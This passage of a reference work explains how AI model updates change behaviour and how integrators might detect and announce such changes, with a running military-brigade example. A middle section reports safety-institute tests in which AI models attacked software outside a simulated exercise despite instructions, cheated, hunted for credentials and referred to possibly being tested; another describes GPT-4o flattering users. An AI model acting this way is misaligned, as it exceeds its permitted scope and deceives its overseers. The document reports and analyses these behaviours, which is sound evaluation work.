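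Chen and colleagues also measured *mismatch*, which is how often the two versions give different final answers, right or wrong. On another arithmetic task, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June. Measuring mismatch requires no answer key, so a unit could do it with last night's reports before anyone knows what the enemy was doing. However, it can't show whether the new version's answers are better.

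All of these models are long obsolete, and the study didn't measure how often current models change. The study tested both versions through the API with default instructions, so its results don't show what users of the ChatGPT app saw.

### Training a new version to keep old answers

A supplier can also try to reduce negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues trained the new model to imitate the old one, giving extra weight to examples the old model had got right so that the new model would copy fewer of its mistakes. Between two image models of the same design, the negative flip rate fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of many models reduced the flip rate further, to 1.70%, but required about 15 times as many weights, which would be impractical for most products.

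Researchers at Apple applied the idea to language models in *MUSCLE* (2024). When the supplier replaces the underlying model, *MUSCLE* adds an adapter (a small set of extra weights) trained for one task. The training draws on the new model for its greater ability and on the old model for the words and answers it got right. The researchers compared the negative flip rate with and without the adapter, on multiple-choice questions and on tasks where the model writes text.

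An armed force could find this attractive because its analysts would have less to relearn. But training an adapter requires access to the model's weights, which an integrator that rents a commercial model usually doesn't have. Each task also needs its own adapter, trained on examples with known good answers. An adapter trained for summaries of patrol reports might not help with translations of intercepted messages. Any remaining negative flips would still need a notice, and they could be harder to find because there would be fewer of them.

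### Searching for differences nobody expected

The methods described so far depend on someone choosing the right tasks and grading rules. If the rules had not mentioned caveats, version B's summaries would have passed. OpenAI's tests before the April 2025 GPT-4o update similarly missed the model's flattery. Since then, researchers have worked on *model diffing*, searching for differences between two models without deciding beforehand what to look for.

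*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to find differences between models using only their answers. Both give the two models the same 1,000 requests, taken from real chatbot conversations. In the simpler method, a language model reads each pair of answers and describes how they differ. Software groups similar descriptions, and a language model turns each group into a claim such as "the new version uses more tables". In the other method, a separate "reader" model processes the answers, and a tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks that model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable pattern in the text. The features whose frequency differs most between the two sets of answers become the claims.

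The researchers checked the claims on 500 new requests. For each pair of answers, a language model judged whether the described behaviour appeared and which model showed it more. *Frequency* is the share of pairs where the behaviour appeared, and *accuracy* is the share of those pairs where the claim was right about which model showed it more. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

They tried both methods on three pairs of models:

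- Other researchers had trained one version of a small model, Qwen, on risky financial advice. Both methods discovered that it gave harmful advice. That claim had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, so a reader of a few dozen answers could easily have missed it. Only the simpler method also noticed that answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.
- One version of another small model, Gemma, had learned to assume that its user was a woman. Both methods missed this completely. They reported shorter and poorer answers instead, which were real side effects of the training.
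- Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite existed in a stable version and a newer preview. Both methods found undocumented differences in style, and a manual check confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

The Gemini result is the closest to the brigade's situation, because it concerns two successive versions of a commercial product that outsiders could test only by sending requests. The method found the difference in the use of tables without anyone having to think of counting them first. The Gemma result shows the main weakness, which is that no method can find a difference that doesn't appear in the text it analyses. The assumption about the user rarely affected the answers to those 1,000 requests. General chatbot conversations would probably not reveal dropped caveats either, since few of them contain a report from a single doubtful source, so the brigade's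 evaluator should use her own reports.

The accuracy figures are not false-alarm rates. In the Gemma test, the simpler method's claim that the altered version invented more facts had an accuracy of 72.0%. The claim held up overall, but the judge saw the behaviour more strongly in the unaltered version 28% of the time. An evaluator could measure false alarms by running the whole procedure on two batches of answers from version A and counting the "differences" it reports. Kempf and colleagues recommend that people check important claims by hand, and they don't consider either method ready to be a safety audit on its own.

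Some researchers instead train a tool called a *crosscoder* on the internal activity of two models at once, to separate features the models share from features only one has. In principle, it could reveal a tendency that the chosen requests never triggered. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to models with different designs, but recommends it only as a first step whose findings need rigorous checking by other means. The method also requires both models' weights, so for most commercial models only the supplier could use it.

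### Two verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI and AISI both compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol before Astra's release in September 2026. OpenAI found that Astra misbehaved less than Sol, while AISI found that it misbehaved more.

For its main comparison, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own employees and had each model redo the final turn of the conversation, while another language model simulated the replies of any tools. An automated monitor rated misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above, and Astra received 34. If each flag belongs to a different task, McNemar's statistic is at least 14.2, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Milder flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. However,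 one category rose because Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

OpenAI has an interest in a good result. Astra's reasoning also referred to the possibility of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for the older model, and a model may behave better than usual when its reasoning includes that possibility. When OpenAI removed the tasks where either model's reasoning had referred to a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than the older model.

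AISI describes a much less ordinary test in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). It gave the models a security exercise in which other language models simulated the entire environment, so nothing real was at risk. In the exercise, internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. AISI counted how often each model completed an attack on software outside the exercise. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never did, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of runs and Astra did in 29.2%. If the two newer models had equal numbers of runs, each had at least 48, the smallest number that fits both percentages. Even with only 48 runs each, luck would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time.

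The percentages are hard to interpret without the test conditions. AISI had switched off the filters that are meant to block such attacks, so 29.2% is not an estimate of what users would see. Astra also sometimes detected signs that the environment was simulated, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results. The wording of the task made a large difference too. In OpenAI's summary of AISI's tests, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% is well below 29.2%, so the two figures probably come from different sets of runs or ways of counting.

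Astra was safer at office work and more dangerous in some security exercises, but safer in others. When OpenAI ran difficult security problems with a forbidden target planted nearby, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. "Security tasks" is therefore too broad a category for predicting how Astra will behave, just as "patrol reports" was too broad for the brigade.

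These results are of little use to a unit that uses AI only to summarise documents. But a unit whose AI agent can run commands on a network should know about AISI's finding, and also that the filters were off and that explicit limits greatly reduced the behaviour. The unit could write those limits into the agent's instructions the same day, though AISI still saw occasional attacks with limits in place.

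Differences between versions are often much smaller than this. In AISI's earlier tests for cheating, GPT-5.4 broke the rules in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.5 did so in 11.4% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. If the later models had a similar number of runs, differences this small could easily be due to chance, and a notice that cheating had fallen and then risen might describe changes that did not happen.

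A test can also be too easy or too hard to show a difference. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) presented results from a simulated company network with strong defences, again with the models' safeguards disabled. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The two newest versions therefore have the same success rate, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the typical successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. A commander who plans around how long such an agent needs would want to know that the new version is nearly three times as fast.

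## What AI companies tell users when a model changes

OpenAI and Anthropic have information about each new model that could help a brigade, and they publish some of it. The most common document is the *release note*, in which the supplier describes one new version. A *change log* is a cumulative, dated record of all changes to a system. Neither company writes these for headquarters analysts, but an integrator who has to warn those analysts would probably start with them.

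She would want to find the date of the change, the versions it affects, what users will notice, what has become worse and what they should do about it. The examples in this comparison all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Documents from Google, which supplies the Gemini models on GenAI.mil, could be better or worse.

### Release notes

OpenAI spreads its release notes over several lists, including *Model Release Notes* for models and *ChatGPT release notes* for the whole app. In October 2026 the app's list had 19 entries, four of which announced new or updated models. The others included MoMo payments in Vietnam and a feature for trying on clothes with a selfie. In the entry for a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI mentions that some paying users may find Terra in a default preset in place of GPT-6.1 Sol. Someone who never opens the model menu could therefore get a different model, and the explanation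 is one sentence in an entry mostly about availability.

A customer who follows only one list can miss a change. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, an independent site's copy of the company's notices, OpenAI updated GPT-6 on October 29 to give more concise answers with less flattery. The change applied to free users and to the substitute model that many paying users get after they reach their message limit. The brigade lost its caveats because of the same kind of change, to more concise answers. OpenAI's list for the app doesn't mention the October 29 change, and its only entry for that day is about usage allowances.

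OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), published on August 6, is a much fuller notice. It reports that in OpenAI's own test on financial, medical and legal questions, the updated model gave answers with at least one factual error about 68% less often than GPT-5.5 Instant. It also explains that the update applied only to ordinary chats and that the version of GPT-5.6 Sol in Work and Codex would stay the same, so readers knew that two different models now had the same name. However, the notice compared the update with GPT-5.5 Instant, so subscribers who had used GPT-5.6 Sol since July couldn't tell how it differed from the version they had been using.

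OpenAI also published old and new answers to a user who asked about cycling to Ocean Beach in San Francisco without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant began with "Probably yes" and mentioned coastal mist and an official warning about dangerous surf. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol began with "Yes" and left out the mist and the surf warning. OpenAI considers the new answer stronger because it "keeps only the details the rider needs". That's reasonable for a cyclist who asked about rain, but in the morning intelligence summary the same kind of cut could present a doubtful sighting as certain. One hand-picked example can't show how often the model drops a warning, but an integrator who read it would know what to test.

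Advice on adapting to a new model is mostly for developers. OpenAI added guides to using, migrating to and prompting eight models or model families in July 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026). These could help an integrator rewrite a system prompt, but an analyst needs different advice, such as when to open the original report.

### System cards, system prompts and the Model Spec

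A *system card* is a supplier's report on the safety tests of a model. OpenAI publishes them for big launches, so a smaller update may not have one. Scores generally can't be compared across cards.

Suppliers don't always publish the wording when they change a system prompt. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a new system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant but described only the intended effect, a more conversational tone that adapts better to context. Anthropic published the line that had made Claude Code worse in April 2026, but only after removing it. An integrator needs the exact wording to run her own reports with and without it.

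OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Its revisions are not a reliable log of behaviour changes. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it usually aims the text zero to three months ahead, and that training may lag behind the text or accidentally teach the model something else. The spec also covers only the model, while the product includes memory, monitoring and other layers. Some revisions probably change nothing for users, such as the removal in August 2026 of outdated guidance for models that came before OpenAI's reasoning models.

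The spec is more useful once someone has noticed a change. OpenAI intends it to help people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature, so an integrator who complains about missing caveats can check whether OpenAI wanted the model to include them. She has to look for revisions to the spec herself, because OpenAI no longer publishes a blog post about each one.

### Retirement notices

Retirement notices usually have the clearest dates. In May 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice that it would retire its o3 model and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5. On November 10, 2026, it announced in *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino version of its combined release notes, that two older voice modes would end on December 11.

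Most of these notices leave out how the replacement will behave. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. The notice named those models, but an analyst who reopened a week-old conversation would have had to find out for herself how their behaviour differed.

OpenAI gave better advice when it decided to retire custom GPTs, which are assistants that users set up with their own instructions. On September 11, it told business customers in its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* that they could start moving to plugins on September 22, that they could not create new GPTs after October 26, and that most existing GPTs would stop working on December 11. It advised them to find out who had created each GPT and who needed it, and then to test the replacement. The same steps would be sensible for the agents on GenAI.mil.

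### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update of April 25, 2025 is the best-documented case of a gap between a release note and what users experienced. In the note, OpenAI said the model handled saved memories better and was better at solving problems in science and mathematics. It also mentioned "subtle changes" that made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes".

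Users found that the model flattered them, and many examples appeared on social media over the weekend, according to BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated*. BGR's writer also asked GPT-4o about the problem and got a denial. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The description "more proactive" gave users no warning of any of this.

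OpenAI reacted quickly:

- On Thursday, April 24, it began the rollout, which it completed the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".
- On Sunday, Altman admitted that recent updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery.
- On Monday, it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
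- On Tuesday, it recorded the reversal in its release notes, and on Friday, May 2, it published a long account of what had gone wrong.

The flattery probably came partly from a change in training. During one stage of training, the model writes answers, software scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. The company believes the update as a whole weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

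OpenAI's standard tests before the launch generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured flattery. It had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The group seemed to like it. Fortune reported that Vox journalist Kelsey Piper guessed at the time that users prefer flattering answers in a side-by-side comparison but find them irritating when they are everywhere. That fits OpenAI's explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the test users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

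The company knew that it had started training on thumbs-up ratings and that some testers were uneasy about the result, and it could have told users both. It hadn't identified flattery as a problem, so it couldn't have listed it as a known one in the note.

On May 2, OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. It also admitted that its notes had contained too little information. It promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, "subtle" or not, and to explain their known limitations. Willison welcomed this as a sign that users would finally get release notes.

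### Ten notes after the promise

OpenAI's Model Release Notes from May 2, 2025 to August 22, 2026 give some idea of whether it kept its promise. They contain ten entries, excluding those about new models, wider availability, retirements and the Model Spec. OpenAI presents all ten as updates or improvements, and one, for GPT-5.3 Instant, also introduced a new version number.

Only the note for a June 2025 voice update has a section on known limitations, in which OpenAI warned of occasional drops in audio quality and rare sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music. In a May 2026 note on GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI told users that they would lose an editing feature called canvas and explained how they could keep using it for a while. Six of the other notes describe only improvements.

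The remaining two describe changes that went wrong. On June 6, 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. The list has no earlier entry for that version. On February 4, 2026, the company disclosed that it had accidentally lowered the "Extended" thinking time of GPT-5.2 on January 10. Some users may have had shorter reasoning for 25 days, despite choosing a setting meant for difficult questions.

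One of the six notes is particularly relevant to the brigade. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant "reduces unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Most chatbot users would probably welcome that. An integrator could have read it as a warning that the model might also drop caveats users need, but OpenAI presented the change as an improvement and didn't discuss that possibility.

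OpenAI has largely failed to explain limitations. Its notes did become more informative in other ways after November 2024, when the company announced an update to GPT-4o mini without describing it.

It's harder to judge whether OpenAI now announces every change, because a list of announcements doesn't include silent ones. OpenAI also announced several changes without adding them to its Model Release Notes, so someone who checked only that list would have missed them. Altman announced a change to GPT-5's tone on X in August 2025, according to Search Engine Journal, and Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) covered the more conversational GPT-5.1 that November. The GPT-5.6 Sol update of August 2026 isn't in the notes either.

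### Faults that nobody could announce beforehand

No promise about release notes would have covered the faults in Claude in August and September 2025, because nobody at Anthropic knew about them. Anthropic later traced them to three bugs:

- From August 5, its routing system sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how the company spread traffic made it much worse on August 29. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.
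- On August 25, engineers introduced a faulty configuration that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the answer. A few people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.
- In late August, engineers rewrote the code that selects each token. They removed an old workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem, but it had been hiding another bug. The software could now lose the most probable token altogether.

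Users began complaining in early August. At first Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. On September 12 Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), a running notice on its status site, that it had found the causes and taken measures against each. It published the full report on September 17, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

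The Claude Code problems of spring 2026 were different because Anthropic had planned all three changes. It lowered the default reasoning effort after its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at that setting. It did not foresee the bug that made the assistant forget its earlier reasoning. Human and automated reviewers had missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. Users had complained for six weeks by the time the company published its report, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

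Before it has found a fault, a supplier can tell customers that it is looking into complaints. Even a vague warning in August 2025 would have given a headquarters a reason to check more summaries against the original reports for a few weeks.

Both of Anthropic's reports are more specific than most of the documents that OpenAI publishes before or during a change:

| Document | Date | Affected versions | Observable change | Known regressions | Advice to users |
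|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o release note (OpenAI, April 2025) | Day the rollout ended | GPT-4o, with no version number | Vague | None | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol announcement (OpenAI, August 2026) | Day of the update | Chat version only | Example answers and error rates | None | How to choose the amount of reasoning |
| Custom GPT retirement notice (OpenAI, September 2026) | A date for each stage | Depends on the customer's plan | Existing GPTs stop working | None | Find creators and users, test replacements |
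| Model Spec revision (OpenAI, August 2026) | Day of the revision | None named | Intended behaviour only | None | None |
| Report on three bugs (Anthropic, September 2025) | Start and end of each, afterwards | By model and cloud service | Specific symptoms | The bugs themselves | Mainly to report bad answers |
| Claude Code report (Anthropic, April 2026) | Start and end of each, afterwards | By model and product | Specific symptoms | Includes a 3% drop on one test | Mainly to report problems |

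Comparing release notes with incident reports is a little unfair, because engineers had weeks of complaints to work from when they wrote the incident reports. But a company doesn't need hindsight to state in its release notes exactly which version is changing.

### Why the notes contain so little

OpenAI has publicly given one reason for incomplete notes. In an August 2024 note on GPT-4o, it wrote that it would like to tell users exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still an area of research. The Decoder reported a similar explanation in April 2025, along with OpenAI's description of its model updates as an "artisanal, multi-person effort". The reason is a good one, and Anthropic's experience suggests that it still applies, since the company's tests repeatedly missed what its users had noticed. But it is weaker than it was in 2024, because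 researchers outside Google have since found undocumented differences between two versions of Gemini just by comparing answers. Immature methods also don't explain why a supplier would leave out something its testers did notice.

Another possible reason is that there are too many small changes to describe, though this isn't convincing for the models themselves. OpenAI combines many small adjustments into each update, and it released only five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. After the GPT-4o episode, it also concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. The app around the model changes far more often than the model does. On September 29, 2026 alone, OpenAI added 16 entries to the app's list, and few customers would read them all. Suppliers could mark the entries that affect answers.

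Trade secrecy may also play a part, although neither company gives it as a reason in these documents. Suppliers have good reason to keep their training methods from competitors, but telling users that "summaries are shorter and contain fewer caveats" reveals almost nothing about those methods, and a competitor with an account could discover the change anyway. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly describes the behaviour the company wants and leaves out most of how the company produces it.

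The risk of misuse is a better reason for silence, at least about safety filters. If a supplier explained exactly which wording a filter no longer catches, attackers would use that wording. A less detailed notice can avoid this. When Anthropic relaxed its biology filters in August 2026, for example, it told customers roughly how many fewer interventions to expect. This risk also doesn't apply to changes in tone or length, which are what the brigade needs to hear about.

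None of these reasons fully explains why OpenAI so often lists improvements without limitations. Release notes are also advertising, and that may be a simpler explanation.

### Government versions

A government customer with a special version can use the public documents as early warnings, but it can't assume that they describe its own system. According to OpenAI's business notes, the company stopped affected customers from creating new custom GPTs on October 26, 2026, except in FedRAMP workspaces, which are for government use. An official who had read only the general notice that September would have wrongly expected the restriction to apply to those workspaces too.

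Public release notes are still useful for planning. The eight-week wait for Gemini 3.1 Pro on GenAI.mil would have given an integrator time to read Google's claims and prepare tests. But the date and list of affected products in the notes would not apply to her users, and the behaviour they describe might not either.

System cards need similar care, because their results apply only to the version and filters that the supplier tested. Claude Gov has a monitor that can't block anything, so a refusal rate for commercial Claude could be badly wrong for Claude Gov. The Model Spec is an even less reliable guide, because developers can override many of its default behaviours and a military product may have instructions that the public never sees.

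Incident reports are useful if they name the affected platforms, as Anthropic's 2025 report on three bugs did. Two of the bugs affected only the company's own service, so a headquarters using Claude through Amazon's cloud could have ruled them out. It could not have ruled out the third, a routing fault that affected up to 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud. An isolated network would not use Anthropic's routing system, but a bug in the token-selection code could still affect it if someone had installed the same software. The integrator would need to ask which release of that software the servers there were running.

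## Writing a notice of changed behaviour

A *behaviour-change notice* tells a defined group of users what the system now does differently and what they should do about it. The brigade's evaluator found that version B did better overall than version A on her 1,000 past reports, but got 40 wrong that A had got right. If she wrote only "improved summarisation" in her notice, she would be accurate, but an analyst who read it might start checking fewer original reports.

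No armed force appears to have published a format for notices about generative AI. Formats for ordinary software meet part of the need, and research on release notes shows what writers tend to leave out.

### Formats for ordinary software

US defence contracts can require a developer to deliver a *version description* with each release. The template is *Software Version Description (SVD)* (2000) by SPAWAR, a US Navy command for electronic systems. Intertek Inform's catalogue entry, *DI-IPSC-81442 Revision A Notice 2* (2021), lists the template as current. The developer must identify the exact version, its intended recipients and every change since the last version, and describe how each change affects the system's operation. The developer must also explain how to check that the installation worked and whom to contact. For each known error, the description tells users how to avoid it and support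 offices how to correct it. A heading for data unique to one site would suit the brigade's system prompt and its vehicle-recognition guide.

The SPAWAR template relies on the developer knowing what each change does. When the weights are new, the list of changes may contain only "replaced the model". The template has no headings for the size of an effect, the tester's uncertainty, untested tasks or going back to the old version.

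Keep a Changelog, a convention that tens of thousands of open-source projects follow, sorts changes into six types: Added, Changed, Deprecated, Removed, Fixed and Security. A change to existing behaviour belongs under Fixed if the old behaviour was a bug, and under Changed if it was intended. With a language model, vendors and users can disagree about which type applies. GPT-5.3 Instant dropped caveats that OpenAI described as unnecessary, so OpenAI might have listed the change under Fixed, while an intelligence analyst would have listed it under Removed. The six types suit an integrator's change log, but a notice to analysts should describe the behaviour itself.

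Release notes are more often incomplete than incorrect. *Demystifying Software Release Note Issues on GitHub* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2022) classified 909 complaints and discussions from 722 software projects. Of the 251 about content, 157 concerned incomplete information and 94 incorrect information. The most common omission was a breaking change, which stops users' own software from working after the update.

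*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that eight of nine AI suppliers published release notes or a change log, but fewer than half documented changes in the behaviour of particular versions, and only two flagged changes relevant to safety. One person did the scoring, though a co-author then audited the evidence. A fixed list of fields in each notice makes omissions visible, though it won't make a supplier more honest.

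### The fields of a usable notice

The 13 fields described here, and the severity levels further on, are this reference's own synthesis, not an existing standard.

A notice should start with the *system and exact version*. A model's name is rarely exact enough. The name `deepseek-chat` covered ten documented releases in 19 months. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 describes tests of "gpt-5-thinking", but customers could request dated copies such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. Abraham and Bucknall could not tell which copy OpenAI had tested. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each deployment by a *hash*, a fingerprint computed from the files, so anyone can later confirm that two copies are identical. An integrator who holds the model's files could do the same.

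She should also record the system prompt, the filters, the document store and the server software. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports that OpenAI changes its infrastructure a few times a year in ways that can alter the same model's output. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) recommends the equivalent of a *lockfile*, which programmers use to fix the exact version of every component. Carelessness can also make the record wrong. Wu and colleagues found 14 complaints about wrong version details, and most of the errors came from copying the previous release note.

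The *effective time* should be when the change reached these users. Mistral, a French AI company, moved its chatbot accounts to a new design in phases from September 14, 2026. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) questioned the chatbot every day through an account that changed on September 27. Mistral's start date would have been 13 days too early for that account. Without the correct time, a commander can't work out which of his past decisions relied on the new version. The year-month-day format that Keep a Changelog recommends avoids confusion between allies who write dates differently.

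The notice should describe the *affected users and tasks* as specifically as the tests allow. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave people descriptions of how an AI performed on particular kinds of cases. The 225 participants judged fake reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds. The descriptions could make people and AI more accurate together, partly because people spotted more of the AI's failures and relied on it more where it was better. None of the tasks was military, and the descriptions covered an AI's behaviour rather than changes in it. The results are still a good reason to write "reports from one unconfirmed source" instead of "some reports".

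Users also need to see the *old behaviour* and the *new behaviour* side by side. *Exploring Relevant Artifacts of Release Notes* (2022) summarises earlier research showing that people who write release notes concentrate on broad changes and design decisions, while readers want detailed comparisons with the previous release. A notice could use the kind of comparison that the Mistral researchers published. After the switch, the chatbot's average comment on a presidential action grew from 31 characters to 90, and its average confidence rating fell from 4.05 to 2.92.

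A notice can describe the visible part of a change but omit the most important part. When the programming library Keras renamed a setting from `samples_per_epoch` to `steps_per_epoch`, its release note gave the new name but left out that the setting's meaning had also changed. A notice telling the brigade only that "Summaries are now shorter" would be incomplete in the same way.

An *example pair* is one input with the output from each version. It lets an analyst recognise the change in her own work, which a percentage can't do. The evaluator should invent the input, because a real report could expose a source. She should run it several times on both versions and print a typical output from each.

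One example can't show how often something happens, so the notice also needs the *size of the change and its uncertainty*. It should include the number of test cases and how much the old version's behaviour varies on its own. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that when Chen and colleagues compared GPT versions, they found that the same version gave a different answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases when asked again. A 4% change might therefore mean a lot or very little, depending on how much the old version varies.

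The *cause* belongs in the notice only if someone has established it. If the writer guesses that the new weights are responsible when the cause is a new line in the system prompt, the commander may give up version B's improvements and still not get his caveats back.

The writer should always list what was not tested, because readers tend to take silence as clearance. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) compared seven Claude models on 25 programming prompts. Code for logins and databases mostly stayed stable from model to model, but tasks that required a strict data format often went wrong. The test was small and run by hand, but it illustrates why good results on patrol reports don't show that version B handles intercepted messages well. To mark gaps, the writer can borrow SPAWAR's rule that if a contract drops a paragraph of the version description, its number and title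 stay in place with the words "This paragraph has been tailored out."

The *required action* must depend on something the operator can see. An analyst can't follow "Double-check reports from a single unconfirmed source" when the summary omits the word that would have identified such a report. She needs a trigger that is still in the summary, such as any mention of enemy armour.

The *means of reverting* should include who can restore the old version, how long that takes and the last date it is possible. That date depends on who hosts the model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed the model until September 10, 143 days later.

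The *contact* should be a duty post that is always staffed, since a named officer may have moved on. Each notice also needs an *expiry* date, because the notice describes version B with its present prompt and filters, and the next change may make the advice wrong. If nobody withdraws old warnings, analysts will go on doing checks that no longer help. On the expiry date, someone should retest the system and renew or cancel the notice.

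### Where version numbers fail

A version number seems like a quick way to show how much has changed. Under Semantic Versioning, a widely used convention, a version has three numbers, such as 3.1.0. The developer raises the first for an incompatible change, the second for a compatible new feature and the third for a compatible bug fix. A program that needs version 3.1.0 of a component can therefore accept 3.2.0, but 4.0.0 has to be checked first.

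This works because the developer must declare a precise public interface, the set of commands that other programs may rely on. A change is incompatible if it breaks something in that declaration. But a language model can accept and return almost any text, so nobody can declare its behaviour in full. The brigade relied on the word "unconfirmed", which no supplier had promised. If versions A and B accept the same requests and return replies in the same format, a developer could follow the convention and number B as a bug fix.

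If the supplier instead treated every lost correct answer as an incompatibility, nearly every new model would get a new first number, because even trivial retraining can produce negative flips. The first number would then not help anyone decide whether to update.

A version can also be compatible for one task and not for another. B kept nearly all of A's correct answers on most reports but far fewer on those from a single unconfirmed source, and no single number could express both results. Semantic Versioning forbids changing a released version, but in AI services the layers around a model can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recounts that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

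Even when developers assign version numbers to models, the numbers are a poor guide to what changed. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) examined 52,227 models on the largest public site for sharing them. It found 148 naming practices, and 40.87% of the changes to weight files were reflected in neither the names nor the documentation. Major versions averaged 31 types of changes and minor versions 10, but the kinds of change did not differ significantly. Anyone can upload a model to the site, so commercial suppliers may well be more consistent.

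A user organisation can declare a small interface, which Chishti and colleagues call a *production contract*. It is a list of measurable rules that a new version must meet before anyone deploys it. The brigade could require that at least 85 of 100 summaries of doubtful reports keep the doubt. The integrator could then raise the first number in her product's version whenever a release failed that rule. This would work only for the few behaviours that somebody thought to list, and Chishti and colleagues chose their thresholds by intuition and consider how to set better ones an open problem. A notice still has to describe changes in other behaviours, because a version number only identifies the system.

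### Severity by consequence

The amount of code or text that changed is a poor guide to severity, as the 100-word limit in Claude Code showed. These levels depend on what could happen to a decision:

| Level | Possible consequence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record | No plausible effect on a decision | Entry in the change log |
| 2. Inform | Operators must work differently, but their usual checks would catch an error before anyone acted on it | Operator's card |
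| 3. Warn | An error could get past the usual checks and change a decision, but an extra check would catch it | Operator's card, commander's notice and the extra check |
| 4. Stop | An error could cause irreversible harm, and there is no reliable extra check | Suspend the task or restore the old version |

Version B is level 3 for the morning intelligence summary, because an analyst has time to open the original report. It would be level 4 if the same summaries went straight to a gun crew with two minutes to act. It is level 1 for drafting a leave roster. The supplier can't set these levels, because its engineers don't know which decisions depend on the output. The integrator can propose a level, and someone in the unit who knows the task should confirm it.

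Abraham and Bucknall propose a different scheme, aimed at suppliers and regulators. It requires a logged disclosure for any change to a component such as a prompt or filter, updated documentation for measurable drift in behaviour, and full re-evaluation for a large shift in capability or refusals. A supplier can apply those rules without knowing anything about the brigade, and the integrator would know from the disclosures when to start testing.

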